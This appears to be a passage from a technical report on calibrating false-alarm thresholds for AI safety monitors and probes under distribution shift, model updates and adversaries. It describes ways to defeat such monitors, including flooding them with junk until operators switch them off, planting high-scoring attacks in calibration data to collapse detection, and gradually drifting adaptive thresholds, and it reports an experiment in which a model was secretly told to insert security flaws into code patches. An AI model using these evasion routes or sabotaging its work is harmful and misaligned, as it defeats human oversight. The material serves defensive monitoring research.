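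The absence of errors in a small group is therefore weak evidence that the group's error rate is low. In a study of clinical decisions, *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) found no errors among one subgroup's 42 cases, but the upper bound on its error rate was 21.6%. The bound is this high largely because of a very strict correction for testing many hypotheses. An ordinary 95% bound would be 6.9%. Under the paper's rule, if a subgroup fails the test, the overall certificate stays in force, but the operator does not certify the subgroup separately or make any claim about it.

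The conformal rule needs less data, but it protects each group only on average over possible calibration sets. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) tested group-wise calibration on software that confirms a safety step in surgery videos. Between 19% and 32% of the calibrated systems exceeded the limit for at least one group.

An operator can pool rare groups, but the guarantee then covers only the pool as a whole. Rahman and colleagues had about 91 fields containing passwords and other credentials, enough to certify a rate of about 3% but not 1%. They combined these with two other high-risk kinds of field and certified the combination. For distressed users, an operator could likewise pool grief, loneliness and acute crisis, but the pooled rate could hide a high rate for the rarest of the three.

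Group limits can also reduce how many questions a model answers. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer multiple-choice questions only when confident enough. With one threshold for all questions, a change in the mix of groups broke the error limit in up to 47% of trials. Separate thresholds for groups of questions removed the violations on one benchmark for two of the three models, but the share of questions those models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder benchmark, the method either made the models decline every question or left some excess errors.

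### Recognising distress while the conversation is happening

Separate thresholds work best when the groups are easy to recognise and differ only by a shift in scores. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) describe such a case, based on harmfulness scores in 23 languages. In languages with little training data, such as Yoruba and Khmer, harmful prompts scored lower but usually remained well separated from harmless ones. Resetting the threshold with one or two labelled examples of each kind often improved classification. A threshold set on so few examples has no certified false alarm rate, but it corrects much of the shift.

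Distress is much harder for software to recognise than language, which it can identify almost perfectly, and the system has to recognise distress before it knows which threshold to apply. The guarantee therefore covers conversations that a classifier labels as distressed, which are not quite the same as conversations with distressed people. Suppose the classifier recognises 80% of distressed users. With the thresholds in the table, the other 20% are given the lower threshold and have a 9% false alarm rate, so the overall rate for distressed users is about 2.6% instead of 1%.

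The distressed users a monitor misses are unlikely to be a random sample. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), which proposes an ethical framework for human-like AI, argues that emotional vulnerability extends well beyond people with clinical conditions, to groups such as long-term carers, new parents, the chronically ill and the bereaved. Many of them may never use a word that a classifier associates with crisis. One way to test for this is *AIPsy-Affect* (2026), a set of emotional scenes written without emotional keywords, each paired with a neutral scene. A classifier that can't distinguish the emotional scenes from the neutral ones is probably relying on vocabulary.

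### Why no method can protect every individual

Ever finer groups would not eventually protect each person, as *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains. The paper studies prediction intervals, such as the range in which a doctor expects a patient's blood pressure to change. Intervals that are right for 95% of patients on average could be wrong for every patient under 25. A benign-score threshold is the upper end of such an interval, so the same reasoning applies to false alarms.

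A stronger guarantee would hold for each exact combination of circumstances. Vovk, and separately Lei and Wasserman, proved that if a method offers this for every possible distribution, its intervals must have infinite expected length wherever circumstances vary continuously. This is because no calibration example matches the next person exactly, so the data can't rule out that people exactly like them always fall outside any finite range. A monitor could meet such a guarantee only in useless ways, such as never triggering or ignoring the score and interrupting 1% of conversations at random.

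Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee, which covers every group above a minimum size, and proved that it is hardly any easier to achieve. For a monitor, keeping the false-alarm rate at or below 1% in every possible group with at least a 5% share requires an overall rate of about 0.05%, the same figure that the α/p bound gives. This is because one of those groups consists of everyone the monitor would wrongly flag, plus enough other people to make up 5%. If the overall rate were 1%, that group's rate would be 20%.

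The way out is to choose the groups in advance. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, give a method that works for any finite list of groups, even if they overlap. This matters because one person can be bereaved, chronically ill and a carer at once, and five overlapping groups can split into as many as 32 separate combinations, most of them too small to calibrate. Applied to a monitor, the method builds each person's threshold from adjustments for the groups they belong to:

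threshold = β₀ + Σ β_G, summed over the person's groups G

It fits these adjustments so that the average false alarm rate within each group meets the target. For a list of m groups, n calibration conversations and a group with share p, the group's false alarm rate lies between

α − m/((n + 1)p) and α

With five groups, a 5% share and a 1% target, 9,999 benign conversations guarantee only that the rate is between 0% and 1%, so the monitor may trigger far less often than the target allows. With 99,999 conversations, the rate is between 0.9% and 1%. A randomized version meets the target exactly, but it has the same weakness to resubmitted requests as other random thresholds.

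Aldirawi and Guo analyse a simpler method for overlapping groups. Applied to a monitor, it would calibrate each group separately and give anyone in several groups the highest of those groups' thresholds. Every group's limit holds, but the monitor detects less. In both methods, someone has to think of a group before the calibration can protect it.

### The objection that higher thresholds abandon people in danger

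A higher threshold for distressed users makes the monitor act on them later or not at all. If some of them are in real danger, equal false alarm rates leave them less protected than before. This objection is serious, but how much it matters depends on the monitor's purpose. If a monitor for weapons requests is slow to flag grieving people, it does little harm unless they are adversaries pretending to grieve. But a monitor for drift into harmful companionship would be least sensitive in the conversations where Lu and colleagues observed that drift.

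In the bell-curve example, benign distressed users' scores are centred on 1. Suppose that the scores of distressed users in danger are centred on 3, so that danger raises their scores as much as it raises everyone else's. Raising the threshold for distressed users from 2.33 to 3.33 then reduces detection from 75% to 37%, the same rate as for other users. If their scores in danger are centred on 2 instead, detection falls from 37% to 9%. The monitor then protects distressed users much less than others, even though the false alarm rates are equal.

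Equal rates may not be the right aim. Under the cost rule of the second view, the required likelihood ratio is about a tenth as large for a group in which danger is ten times as common. If a false alarm also does that group ten times as much harm, the two adjustments almost cancel. But the cost rule can't make up for a score that barely distinguishes distress from danger. With the required likelihood ratio of 20 used earlier, and the scores of distressed users in danger centred on 2, the best threshold is 4.5, which catches 0.6% of those users.

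The most complete solution is therefore a better score, and some evidence suggests that better training data can provide one. When Kale and Vishwanath added harmless look-alikes to the training data of their prompt-injection probes, false alarms on look-alikes fell from 92–98% to 3–16%. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the new probes caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 91% before. McKenzie and colleagues raised their probe's average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94 with 32 labelled examples from the data it would be used on, and above 0.97 with 256. The same approach for distress would add benign conversations about grief and fear to the training set, each matched with a dangerous one on the same subject. This is promising, but hidden instructions may be much easier to distinguish from their look-alikes than dangerous conversations are from benign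 ones about despair.

An operator could also try to remove the topic's effect from an existing score. A user's message predicts most of the next projection, so the monitor could subtract the predicted value and score only the remainder, which is how far the model has moved beyond what such messages usually cause. But if emotional topics themselves make a model more likely to behave badly, the subtraction would also remove some evidence of risk.

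Until the score improves, changing the intervention looks better than raising the threshold. Suppose the threshold stays at 2.33 for everyone, but an alarm on a distressed user triggers a second check that clears 90% of benign conversations and confirms 90% of dangerous ones. The system then interrupts about 0.9% of benign distressed users, slightly fewer than with the higher threshold. It also catches about a third of the dangerous conversations centred on 2, compared with 9% at the higher threshold. The gain shrinks if the second check makes the same mistakes as the probe, for instance because both react to the word "kill". In the journaling app that Kim built, a second model reviewed five alerts about unusually intense entries and cancelled all of them, but five alerts are too few to tell whether it would have kept a real one.

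An alarm can also change the model's behaviour without interrupting the user, for example by switching on an activation cap. Mistaking an ordinary user for a distressed one, or the reverse, then does less harm than a wrong refusal would. Gentle responses can still do harm, however. *Situating Vulnerability* warns that generic reassurance can teach people that their distress is something to soothe rather than understand, and that a slightly wrong word can confirm their sense that no one understands them. An operator who relies on gentler interventions should therefore measure how often distressed users receive them unnecessarily and set a limit on that rate, even if it is looser than the limit on refusals.

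## Whether thresholds can follow changing traffic

Separate thresholds for each group still meet their error limits when the mix of groups changes, but not when the conversations within a group change. An operator who expects such shifts can reweight the old calibration examples, adjust the threshold after each false alarm, or monitor for shifts and recalibrate when one occurs.

### Reweighting the calibration examples

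If one kind of conversation becomes three times as common, each calibration example of that kind can count three times. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, turned this idea into a guarantee. Let w(x) be how common conversations like x are in new traffic, divided by how common they were in the calibration data. With n calibration conversations and a new conversation x, calibration conversation i gets the weight

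pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x))

and the new conversation gets w(x) divided by the same sum. For a 1% target, the threshold is the lowest calibration score at which the new conversation and all the higher-scoring calibration examples together have at most 1% of the weight. If every w is 1, this is the ordinary conformal rule.

In the earlier example, the distressed share of benign traffic rises from 5% to 15%, so distressed conversations get w = 15/5 = 3 and the rest get 85/95, or about 0.9. Suppose 50 of 999 calibration conversations are distressed, and the four highest scores come, in order, from a distressed user, an ordinary user and two more distressed users. The ordinary rule puts the threshold at the tenth-highest score. With the weights, the top three scores count for 6.9 out of about 1,000, and the new conversation adds 0.9 or 3, bringing the sum to at most 9.9, which is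 within 1%. Including the fourth score would exceed 1%, so the threshold rises to the fourth-highest score.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements from NASA aerofoils, using prediction intervals that should contain 90% of the measurements. After they deliberately changed the mix of test conditions, ordinary intervals contained 82.2% and weighted ones 90.8%. They also estimated the weights by training a classifier to distinguish old conditions from new ones. If the classifier gives x a probability p of being new, w(x) is proportional to p/(1 − p). Intervals using these estimated weights contained 91.0%. Estimating the weights this way requires a sample of new traffic but no labels.

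The cost is a smaller effective sample size, for which the usual approximation is

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

In the example, the 999 conversations are worth about 825. If the distressed share had risen from 1% to 15% instead, w would be 15 for distressed conversations, and the 999 would be worth only about 335. A new conversation with a distressed user would have about 1.5% of the total weight. This exceeds the 1% limit, so the threshold for that user would be infinite and the monitor could never trigger on them.

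The guarantee also assumes that the distribution of benign scores within each kind of conversation hasn't changed. Reweighting can correct for an increase in conversations about grief, but not for a change in how bereaved people write or for a subject missing from the calibration set.

Estimating the weights is harder for text than for aerofoils, which Tibshirani and colleagues described with five numbers. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) convert prompts into embeddings and estimate the weights from those. They also replace the new prompt's w with a fixed value λ, normally the largest w in the calibration set, so that one very unusual prompt can't make the threshold infinite.

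Researchers tested 16 models on multiple-choice questions, calibrating on one subject and testing on another, for 272 pairs of subjects. They wanted each model's lists of possible answers to include the correct one 90% of the time. With ordinary conformal prediction, every model fell below 90% on some pairs, and several did so on more than half. Weighting raised the median inclusion rate for every model but made the lists slightly longer.

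A 1% false alarm limit is much harder to meet than the 10% error limit Lin and colleagues use. They prove that λ makes up between 1/(n_eff + 1) and 1/(√n_eff + 1) of the total weight. Under a 1% limit, the threshold is therefore infinite and the monitor never triggers if n_eff is below 99, and a finite threshold is guaranteed only if n_eff is at least 9,801. If the distressed share rose from 1% to 15%, λ would be 15, and the 999 conversations would give an infinite threshold for everyone.

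### When nobody can describe the shift

Sometimes an operator knows that traffic is drifting but not how. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, let the operator choose weights between 0 and 1 without looking at the data, for example by counting recent conversations more. The false alarm rate is then at most

α + Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

Here dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of the scores changes if calibration conversation i and the new conversation swap places. It is a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For independent conversations, dᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between the two conversations' score distributions. If the data are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the ordinary guarantee holds.

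Suppose the distance between a past conversation's scores and today's grows steadily with the conversation's age, from zero to 1% over the last 999 conversations. With equal weights, this drift can add as much as 1 percentage point to the false alarm rate, so a rate meant to stay below 1% could reach 2%. If each conversation counts 0.5% less than the one after it, the drift adds at most about 0.4 points, but the effective sample size falls to about 390.

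The bound can be very loose. When the distressed share rises from 5% to 15%, the old and new score distributions can be up to 10% apart, and the bound then allows a false alarm rate of about 20%, compared with the actual rate of 2% in the earlier example. The bound is a good reason to favour recent examples, but operators usually can't use it to guarantee a false alarm rate, because they don't know the distances needed to calculate it.

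### Adjusting the threshold after each false alarm

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about the traffic and correct the threshold as errors occur. Applied to a monitor, their rule is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where α is the target, αₜ is the false alarm level currently used to set the threshold, and γ is a step size. The error errₜ is 1 if benign conversation t triggered the monitor and 0 if it didn't. A larger γ adapts faster but makes the threshold less stable.

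With a 1% target and γ = 0.005, the value in their experiments, each benign conversation that raises no alarm increases the level by 0.005 percentage points, and each false alarm lowers it by 0.495 points. If the level starts at 1%, three false alarms in quick succession take it below zero. The threshold is then infinite, so the monitor cannot raise an alarm until about 97 more benign conversations have passed.

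After T benign conversations, the average false alarm rate differs from the target by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

With a starting level of 1%, this is about 2 percentage points after 10,000 labelled cases and 0.02 points after a million. The proof starts by bounding the level. It can't fall below −γ, because a monitor that is off raises no false alarms, so the level can only rise. For a similar reason, it can't rise above 1 + γ. Adding up all the updates then gives the number of false alarms as αT + (α₁ − αₜ₊₁)/γ, where t = T.

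The same sum gives a much tighter limit on excess false alarms. Since the last level is at least −γ, the number of false alarms can exceed 1% of benign conversations by at most (0.01 + 0.005)/0.005 = 3. The 2-point figure is larger mainly because it also covers the opposite error, where the threshold is too high and the monitor raises too few false alarms.

Adjusting a threshold as traffic changes depends on knowing which alarms were false. Gibbs and Candès tested their method on stock market volatility, where the next day's price shows whether the prediction was right. During the 2008 financial crisis, prediction intervals with a fixed level fell short of their 90% coverage target for the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adjusted intervals stayed close to it. Conversations provide no such feedback, so someone has to review the alarms. The operator can probably assume that conversations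 that raised no alarm were benign, since nearly all of them are.

If reviewers mistakenly accept half of the false alarms as justified, the recorded false-alarm rate settles at 1% but the true rate settles at 2%. If the operator skips the reviews and counts every alarm as false, the procedure controls the flag rate instead, so the threshold rises when more of the traffic is dangerous.

The false-alarm rate can also be very high in some weeks even when its long-run average is on target. Suppose traffic is unusually calm and 4,000 benign conversations pass without a false alarm, so the level climbs from 1% to 21%. When ordinary traffic returns, the monitor at first interrupts about a fifth of benign conversations, and it raises about 40 extra false alarms before the level is back at 1%. The average over the whole period is still 1%, because a 1% rate would have produced 40 false alarms during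 the calm period.

Capping the level would prevent most of this. With a cap of 2%, by the same calculation, the number of false alarms in any stretch of traffic can exceed 1% of its benign conversations by at most five. However, the capped monitor misses more dangerous conversations, because it no longer makes up for calm periods and still switches off after a burst of false alarms.

### Adjusting decisions directly

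*Conformal Decision Theory* (2023) applies the same kind of feedback to a decision rule instead of a prediction:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

Here λ is how cautious the rule is, ℓₜ is the loss from the latest decision (between 0 and 1), and η is the step size. For a monitor, λ could be the threshold, and the loss could be 1 for a false alarm. The guarantee requires that enough caution eventually prevents losses. A monitor meets this condition because a high enough threshold prevents all alarms.

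*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) used this rule to limit sabotage by an AI agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems. When writing the most thorough patch, it had a 50% chance of receiving a secret instruction to insert a security flaw. Ten calls to a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch for anything suspicious. The system subtracted λ times a penalty from each patch's usefulness and chose the patch with the highest result. The penalty measured how far a patch's scores were from those of the least thorough patch.

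For targets of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%, the system chose sabotaged patches 1.3%, 5.0%, 9.7% and 17.0% of the time. These rates are close to the targets, but at the 5% target the chosen patches solved only 14.3% of the problems, compared with 29.0% with no oversight and 12.0% when the system always chose the least thorough patch.

The system also received immediate feedback on whether each chosen patch contained a flaw, which would rarely happen in practice. If feedback arrives up to D decisions late, the bound on the average loss after T decisions rises by D/T. With delays of up to 500 decisions, the bound rises by 5 percentage points after 10,000 decisions and by 0.05 points after a million. Overman and Bayati consider the method less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes. It seems better suited to false alarms, which are frequent enough to learn from and usually do less harm individually.

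### Detecting a shift and then recalibrating

Another option is to change the threshold only when the scores appear to have shifted. Leong (2026) tested this in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, using four classifiers that read text rather than activations. After the paper first appeared in June 2026, Leong corrected two errors in the detection code, reran the main experiment, and got almost the same results.

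The detector compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed sample of earlier ones. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative distributions. For example, if 5% of the earlier scores and 30% of the recent ones are above 0.4, the distance is at least 0.25. The detector reports a shift when the distance exceeds a limit set using streams of harmless prompts.

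Leong combined the four classifiers with five kinds of shift, two window sizes and 20 random seeds, for 800 runs. Each run had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones, such as paraphrased harmful requests, prompts in Singlish or public jailbreaks. In 86.8% of runs, the detector reported the shift after it began and reported none on a matching harmless stream. The other runs failed because of premature or false reports, not missed shifts. With the shorter window, the average delay was 39.7 prompts, ranging from about 24 to 94 depending on the classifier and shift.

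These shifts were probably easier to detect than most changes in benign traffic, because the shifted prompts were mostly harmful and the earlier ones were all harmless. A second experiment used only harmless prompts, drawn from a mix of sources including code, creative writing and longer conversations. For the one classifier tested, the detector's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the limit using representative traffic reduced it to 2.6%. Creative writing caused most of the increase, and emotional conversations could plausibly have the same effect.

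A CUSUM may detect smaller shifts than the window-based detector. In Leong's simulation, the CUSUM detected a change in 4% of prompts after about 930 prompts, while the window-based detector needed a change in 20%. But on mixed harmless traffic, the CUSUM's false alarm rate was 100% in one run and 6.6% in another, and Leong did not resolve the difference.

After detecting a shift, Leong's system reweighted its calibration examples with a simplified version of the method of Tibshirani and colleagues. For three of the four classifiers, every calibration example received the minimum weight, which is nearly the same as not weighting at all. This happened because the embeddings had between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, and the model that estimated the weights could separate old prompts from new ones perfectly. The effective sample size was about 300 out of 300, so an operator who checked only that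 number would have missed the problem.

Leong partly fixed this by reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variation. Coverage is the share of prompts whose true label is in the set of labels the system considers possible. On public jailbreaks, with a 90% target, it rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 dimensions, the weights collapsed again for both. Leong didn't test whether PCA restored coverage on the other shifts. All the calibration prompts were harmless and all the shifted ones were harmful, so the results don't measure how well weighting corrects for a change in benign traffic.

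The repaired weights left effective sample sizes of only about 20 and 85, both below the 99 needed for a 1% false alarm limit under Lin and colleagues' rule. Activations also have thousands of dimensions, so an activation monitor could easily have the same problem. If the operator knows that only the mix of topics or languages has changed, calculating the weights from those shares alone is safer. Otherwise, fresh benign conversations are more reliable than reweighted old ones.

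### When the model itself changes

A model update can change the activations even if users write the same things. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models, froze them and tested them after 12 kinds of update. After quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in only 0.8–3.3% of tests. After fine-tuning with small add-on weights, it fell by that much in 43–54%. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, and those that distinguish unsafe requests from safe look-alikes were the most stable.

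The updated model's activations usually still contained the information, but in a different direction. Probes retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also repaired probes without labels by running the same prompts through both models and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This repaired all 111 damaged probes in the test, although a repair only had to recover half of the lost AUROC or bring it above 0.70 to count as successful.

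Shire and Kim found that a probe can also keep its AUROC while its threshold stops working. By Duan's criteria, the probe would not count as damaged in any of their 18 comparisons, but the false alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. The table shows five updates, in each case with the threshold originally set for 1% false alarms. "Instruct" versions are trained to follow instructions. The test prompts differ between some rows, so the detection rates are comparable only within a row.

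| Update | False alarm rate, compared with before | Detection before | Detection after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruct | 17.4 times | 39.6% | 79.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 times | 41.3% | 68.1% |
| Llama 3 8B to 3.1 8B, both instruct | 2.3 times | 77.3% | 83.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B, last training stage | 1.1 times | 83.1% | 83.5% |
| Mistral 7B instruct, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.06 times | 73.8% | 36.5% |

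Most of the gain in detection after the first update came from a threshold that had become too low, but an operator who looked only at detection would welcome the update. The last update is more dangerous because users complain less, which makes it easier to overlook that the monitor misses nearly two thirds of harmful prompts.

Shire and Kim propose a check that needs only stored benign prompts. It compares the mean and standard deviation of the prompts' scores before and after the update, then estimates the new false alarm rate by assuming the scores are normally distributed. For example, a threshold of 2.33 gives a 1% false alarm rate when the scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the update changes these to 0.5 and 1.1, the estimated rate rises to 4.8%.

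They ran the bell-curve check on probes at many layers in the first group of updates. It flagged 91.8% of the cases in which the false alarm rate had doubled or halved, and passed 89.8% of the rest. A rule based on AUROC flagged only 1.9% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test flagged more of those cases than the bell-curve check did, but passed only 54.3% of the rest, because it reacts to any change in the scores, including changes that don't affect the false alarm rate.

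The simplest repair is to run the stored benign prompts through the new model and set the threshold again. In the first group of updates, resetting the threshold brought the average false alarm rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target. Mapping the activations back, as Duan did, is not a substitute. With one way of fitting the map, the false alarm rate at the old threshold was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases, and with another, in 13. An operator who repairs or retrains a probe therefore also has to reset its threshold.

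If users have changed along with the model, the operator needs recent benign conversations instead of stored prompts. The operator can run these conversations through the new model and reset the threshold before release.

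## What the guarantees say about adversaries

Fresh benign conversations can correct a threshold when ordinary users or the model change. Adversaries are a different problem because they change what they write to avoid the monitor.

A false alarm guarantee covers only benign conversations, so it still holds when an adversary evades the monitor. Evasion lowers the detection rate, for which the guarantee sets no minimum. Kramár and colleagues report that their improvements to Gemini's probes did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt, and they cite work arguing that such a reduction may be impossible.

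An adversary can still cause false alarms on purpose. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, describe "red herring" attacks, which send junk that sets off a detector until its operator turns it off. Suppose a monitor has a false alarm rate of 1% on genuine users' conversations. If one conversation in 100 is harmless junk that always triggers the monitor, that rate stays at 1%, but reviewers have about twice as many false alarms to read.

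### Why a limit on misses is harder to guarantee

The calibration methods work just as well for limiting misses. Schirmer and colleagues apply them to dangerous examples and choose the highest threshold that still catches enough of those examples. With 29 independent dangerous conversations, an operator could set the threshold just below the lowest score and have 95% confidence that the monitor misses at most 10% of such conversations.

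The limit on misses holds only if future attacks come from the same distribution as the calibration attacks. Schirmer and colleagues tested their limit only on mathematics, where wrong solutions aren't designed to evade detection. Attackers do try to evade detection, and they can do it without inventing a new attack. Suppose a monitor catches all attacks of nine kinds and none of a tenth, and the ten kinds are equally common during calibration. The monitor then misses 10% of attacks, but if every attacker later switches to the tenth kind, it misses all of them.

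Benign users have no comparable reason to raise their scores. Their conversations drift, but not towards the monitor's weak points, so exchangeability is a much more reasonable approximation for false alarms than for misses.

### Attacks hidden in the calibration data

Adversaries can also shift the threshold if their conversations enter the calibration data. Suppose an operator wants a 1% false alarm rate on benign conversations, so they take 10,000 unlabelled conversations and set the threshold so that 100 score above it. If 50 of those 100 are attacks and the other 9,950 conversations in the sample are benign, the benign false alarm rate is only about 0.5%. The threshold is then too high, and the monitor catches fewer attacks than it could.

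*Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (2024) explains that calibrating on a contaminated mixture gives a guarantee for future draws from that mixture, not for clean ones. An operator who calibrates this way controls the mixture's overall flag rate and is mistaken to treat it as the false alarm rate.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, give a general bound. With n₀ benign conversations and n₁ hidden attacks in the sample, it can be written as

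false alarm rate ≤ α − (n₁/(n₀ + 1)) × (d − α)

where α is the target and d is the expected share of the hidden attacks that score above the threshold. In the example d is 1, and the bound is 0.503%. If the hidden attacks score no higher than benign conversations, d equals α and they make no difference.

If attacks in the sample score lower than the rest of the data, the false alarm rate can exceed the target, but not by much. Barber and colleagues show that when a share ε of the data is corrupt, the limit on the error rate rises from α to at most α/(1 − ε). Even if a fifth of the sample were low-scoring attacks, the limit for a 1% target would rise only to 1.25%. An operator who knows an upper limit on ε can compensate by setting the target to α(1 − ε), which is 0.8% here.

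High-scoring attacks do much more damage, by reducing detection. The next table is based on the earlier bell curves, with ordinary scores centred on 0 and adversarial scores on 2, and on the assumption that all the hidden attacks score above the threshold.

| Hidden attacks among 10,000 conversations | Benign false alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 37% |
| 20 | 0.8% | 34% |
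| 50 | 0.5% | 28% |
| 90 | 0.1% | 14% |
| More than 100 | Can reach 0% | Can reach 0% |

*Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (Zhang, Zhang and He, 2026) proves that this collapse happens exactly when the contaminated share reaches α. Below that share, the clean scores limit how far the threshold can rise, but above it the threshold can go as high as the planted scores. A stricter false alarm target is therefore easier to sabotage. At a 0.1% target, 11 planted conversations with very high scores among 10,000 are enough to cause the collapse.

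Deleting the highest-scoring conversations before calibrating is a remedy only if someone reads them first and keeps the benign ones. In the worked example, deleting all 100 flagged conversations would remove 50 benign ones. The new threshold would flag another 99 conversations, and the benign false alarm rate would be about 1.5%.

Bashari and colleagues instead have people label the highest-scoring examples and delete only the confirmed outliers. They tested this on six image collections with a 1% target, where 3% of the calibration images were outliers:

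| Calibration data | False alarm rate | Detection, relative to the contaminated sample |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated sample, unchanged | 0.5% | 1.00 |
| Top 3% deleted without labels | 2.7% | 2.79 |
| Top 50 labelled, outliers deleted | 1.0% | 1.52 |
| 50 random images labelled, only the clean ones kept | 0% | 0 |
| All outliers removed (ideal case) | 1.0% | 1.55 |

Labeling the 50 highest-scoring examples recovered nearly all the lost detection, whereas labeling 50 at random left a sample smaller than the 99 that a 1% limit requires. The supporting theorem holds if the operator labels at most a share α of the sample, which in the worked example means reading only the 100 flagged conversations. The outliers in these tests were ordinary images of other things, not attempts to mislead the reviewers.

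### Thresholds that follow recent traffic

Adversaries have one chance to contaminate a one-off calibration sample, but they get a new chance every day if the system recalculates the threshold from the latest 10,000 conversations. Anyone who supplies enough of that traffic can move the threshold.

Kloft and Laskov calculated how fast this can happen to a simple detector that flags any point too far from the average of past data. The attacker sends points just inside the acceptance radius, and each one moves the average a little further. If the detector starts with n points and keeps all its data, i attack points move the average by at most ln(1 + i/n) acceptance radii. If it keeps only n points at a time, they can move it by i/n radii. With n = 10,000, moving the average by three radii takes about 191,000 attack points if the detector keeps everything, but 30,000 if it keeps only n points.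 However, discarding old data is what lets the detector follow legitimate changes in traffic.

Limiting the attacker's share of the traffic helps more. If that share is ν, the average shift in the basic model never exceeds ν/(1 − ν) times the radius, however long the attack lasts. At 5% of traffic, the limit is about a twentieth of the radius. A percentile threshold is much more vulnerable, because an attacker needs only 1% of traffic to capture a 1% threshold. Sampling one conversation per account would reduce a heavy user's share, but not the share of someone with many accounts.

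Thresholds that adjust after each reviewed alarm are vulnerable in a different way, through errors in the review. If three real attacks come in quick succession and reviewers mistake them for innocent requests, the online rule of Gibbs and Candès, with the settings used earlier, would switch the monitor off for a while, just as it would after three false alarms.

Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, prove that the possible error in the long-run rate grows with the imbalance between the two kinds of wrong report. Honest mistakes in both directions partly cancel out, but an adversary would push in only one. Their remedies include ignoring reports that can't be true, such as a reported false alarm when the threshold was above the highest possible score. Another remedy is to set the threshold to an extreme value in some rounds, so that the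 correct report is known in advance and the system can learn how often reports are wrong. For a monitor, some of those rounds would mean interrupting people regardless of their score. Adding conversations with known labels to the reviewers' queue would provide similar information without interrupting anyone.

Three precautions cover most of this, and each has a cost:

- A labelled audit of the highest scores removes planted attacks before they affect the threshold, but it takes reviewers' time and depends on their judgement.
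- A frozen set of benign conversations, collected and checked once, is out of reach for later adversaries. It also goes stale, so it works best as a reference: if the threshold from recent traffic moves far from the frozen one, someone should find out why.
- A limit on adjustment restricts how far the threshold can move without human approval.

The limit should cover how far the threshold moves in total as well as how fast it moves. Suppose the threshold in the bell-curve example starts at 2.33 and may rise by 0.1 a week. A patient adversary could raise it to 3.13 in eight weeks, and detection would fall from 37% to 13%. If the threshold may never exceed 2.58, the score that 0.5% of the frozen conversations exceed, detection of the same attacks can't fall below 28%. The drawback is that a harmless change in traffic, such as many more conversations about grief, will cause extra false alarms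 until someone approves a higher threshold.

### Guarantees for bounded attacks

Robust conformal methods try to extend the guarantee to adversaries by assuming a limit on what they can do, usually a maximum distance. The definition in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) requires the guarantee to hold for every altered input within a distance ε of the original. The method computes the worst score any such alteration could produce and accounts for it when calibrating. This is necessary because changes too small to notice can drastically reduce the coverage of ordinary conformal methods, as *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) shows.

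*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) allows two kinds of change at once. Every score may move by up to ε, and a share ρ of the examples may change by any amount. To keep false alarms below α in the worst case, the operator finds the score that only α − ρ of benign conversations exceed, and adds ε. With a 1% target, ρ = 0.5% and ε = 0.2, the threshold in the bell-curve example rises from 2.33 to 2.78, and detection falls from 37% to 22%. If ρ reaches α, no useful threshold remains.

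This guarantee protects benign users against changes in benign traffic, which adversaries don't control. To limit misses, the operator has to reverse the calculation and apply it to attacks. In the same example, a monitor allowed to miss 10% of attacks needs a threshold of 0.72, which flags 24% of ordinary conversations. Allowing for ρ = 5% and ε = 0.5 lowers the threshold to −0.14, which flags 56% of them. A better probe would reduce these false alarms, but allowing for adversaries would still add some.

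Such limits also probably don't describe attacks in text. Aolaritei and colleagues tested their method on images, where an attacker may want a picture to look unchanged, and a small distance captures that aim. A person who wants dangerous instructions doesn't need the request to resemble any particular earlier request. There may be no original message to measure a distance from, and two messages with the same meaning can have no words in common.

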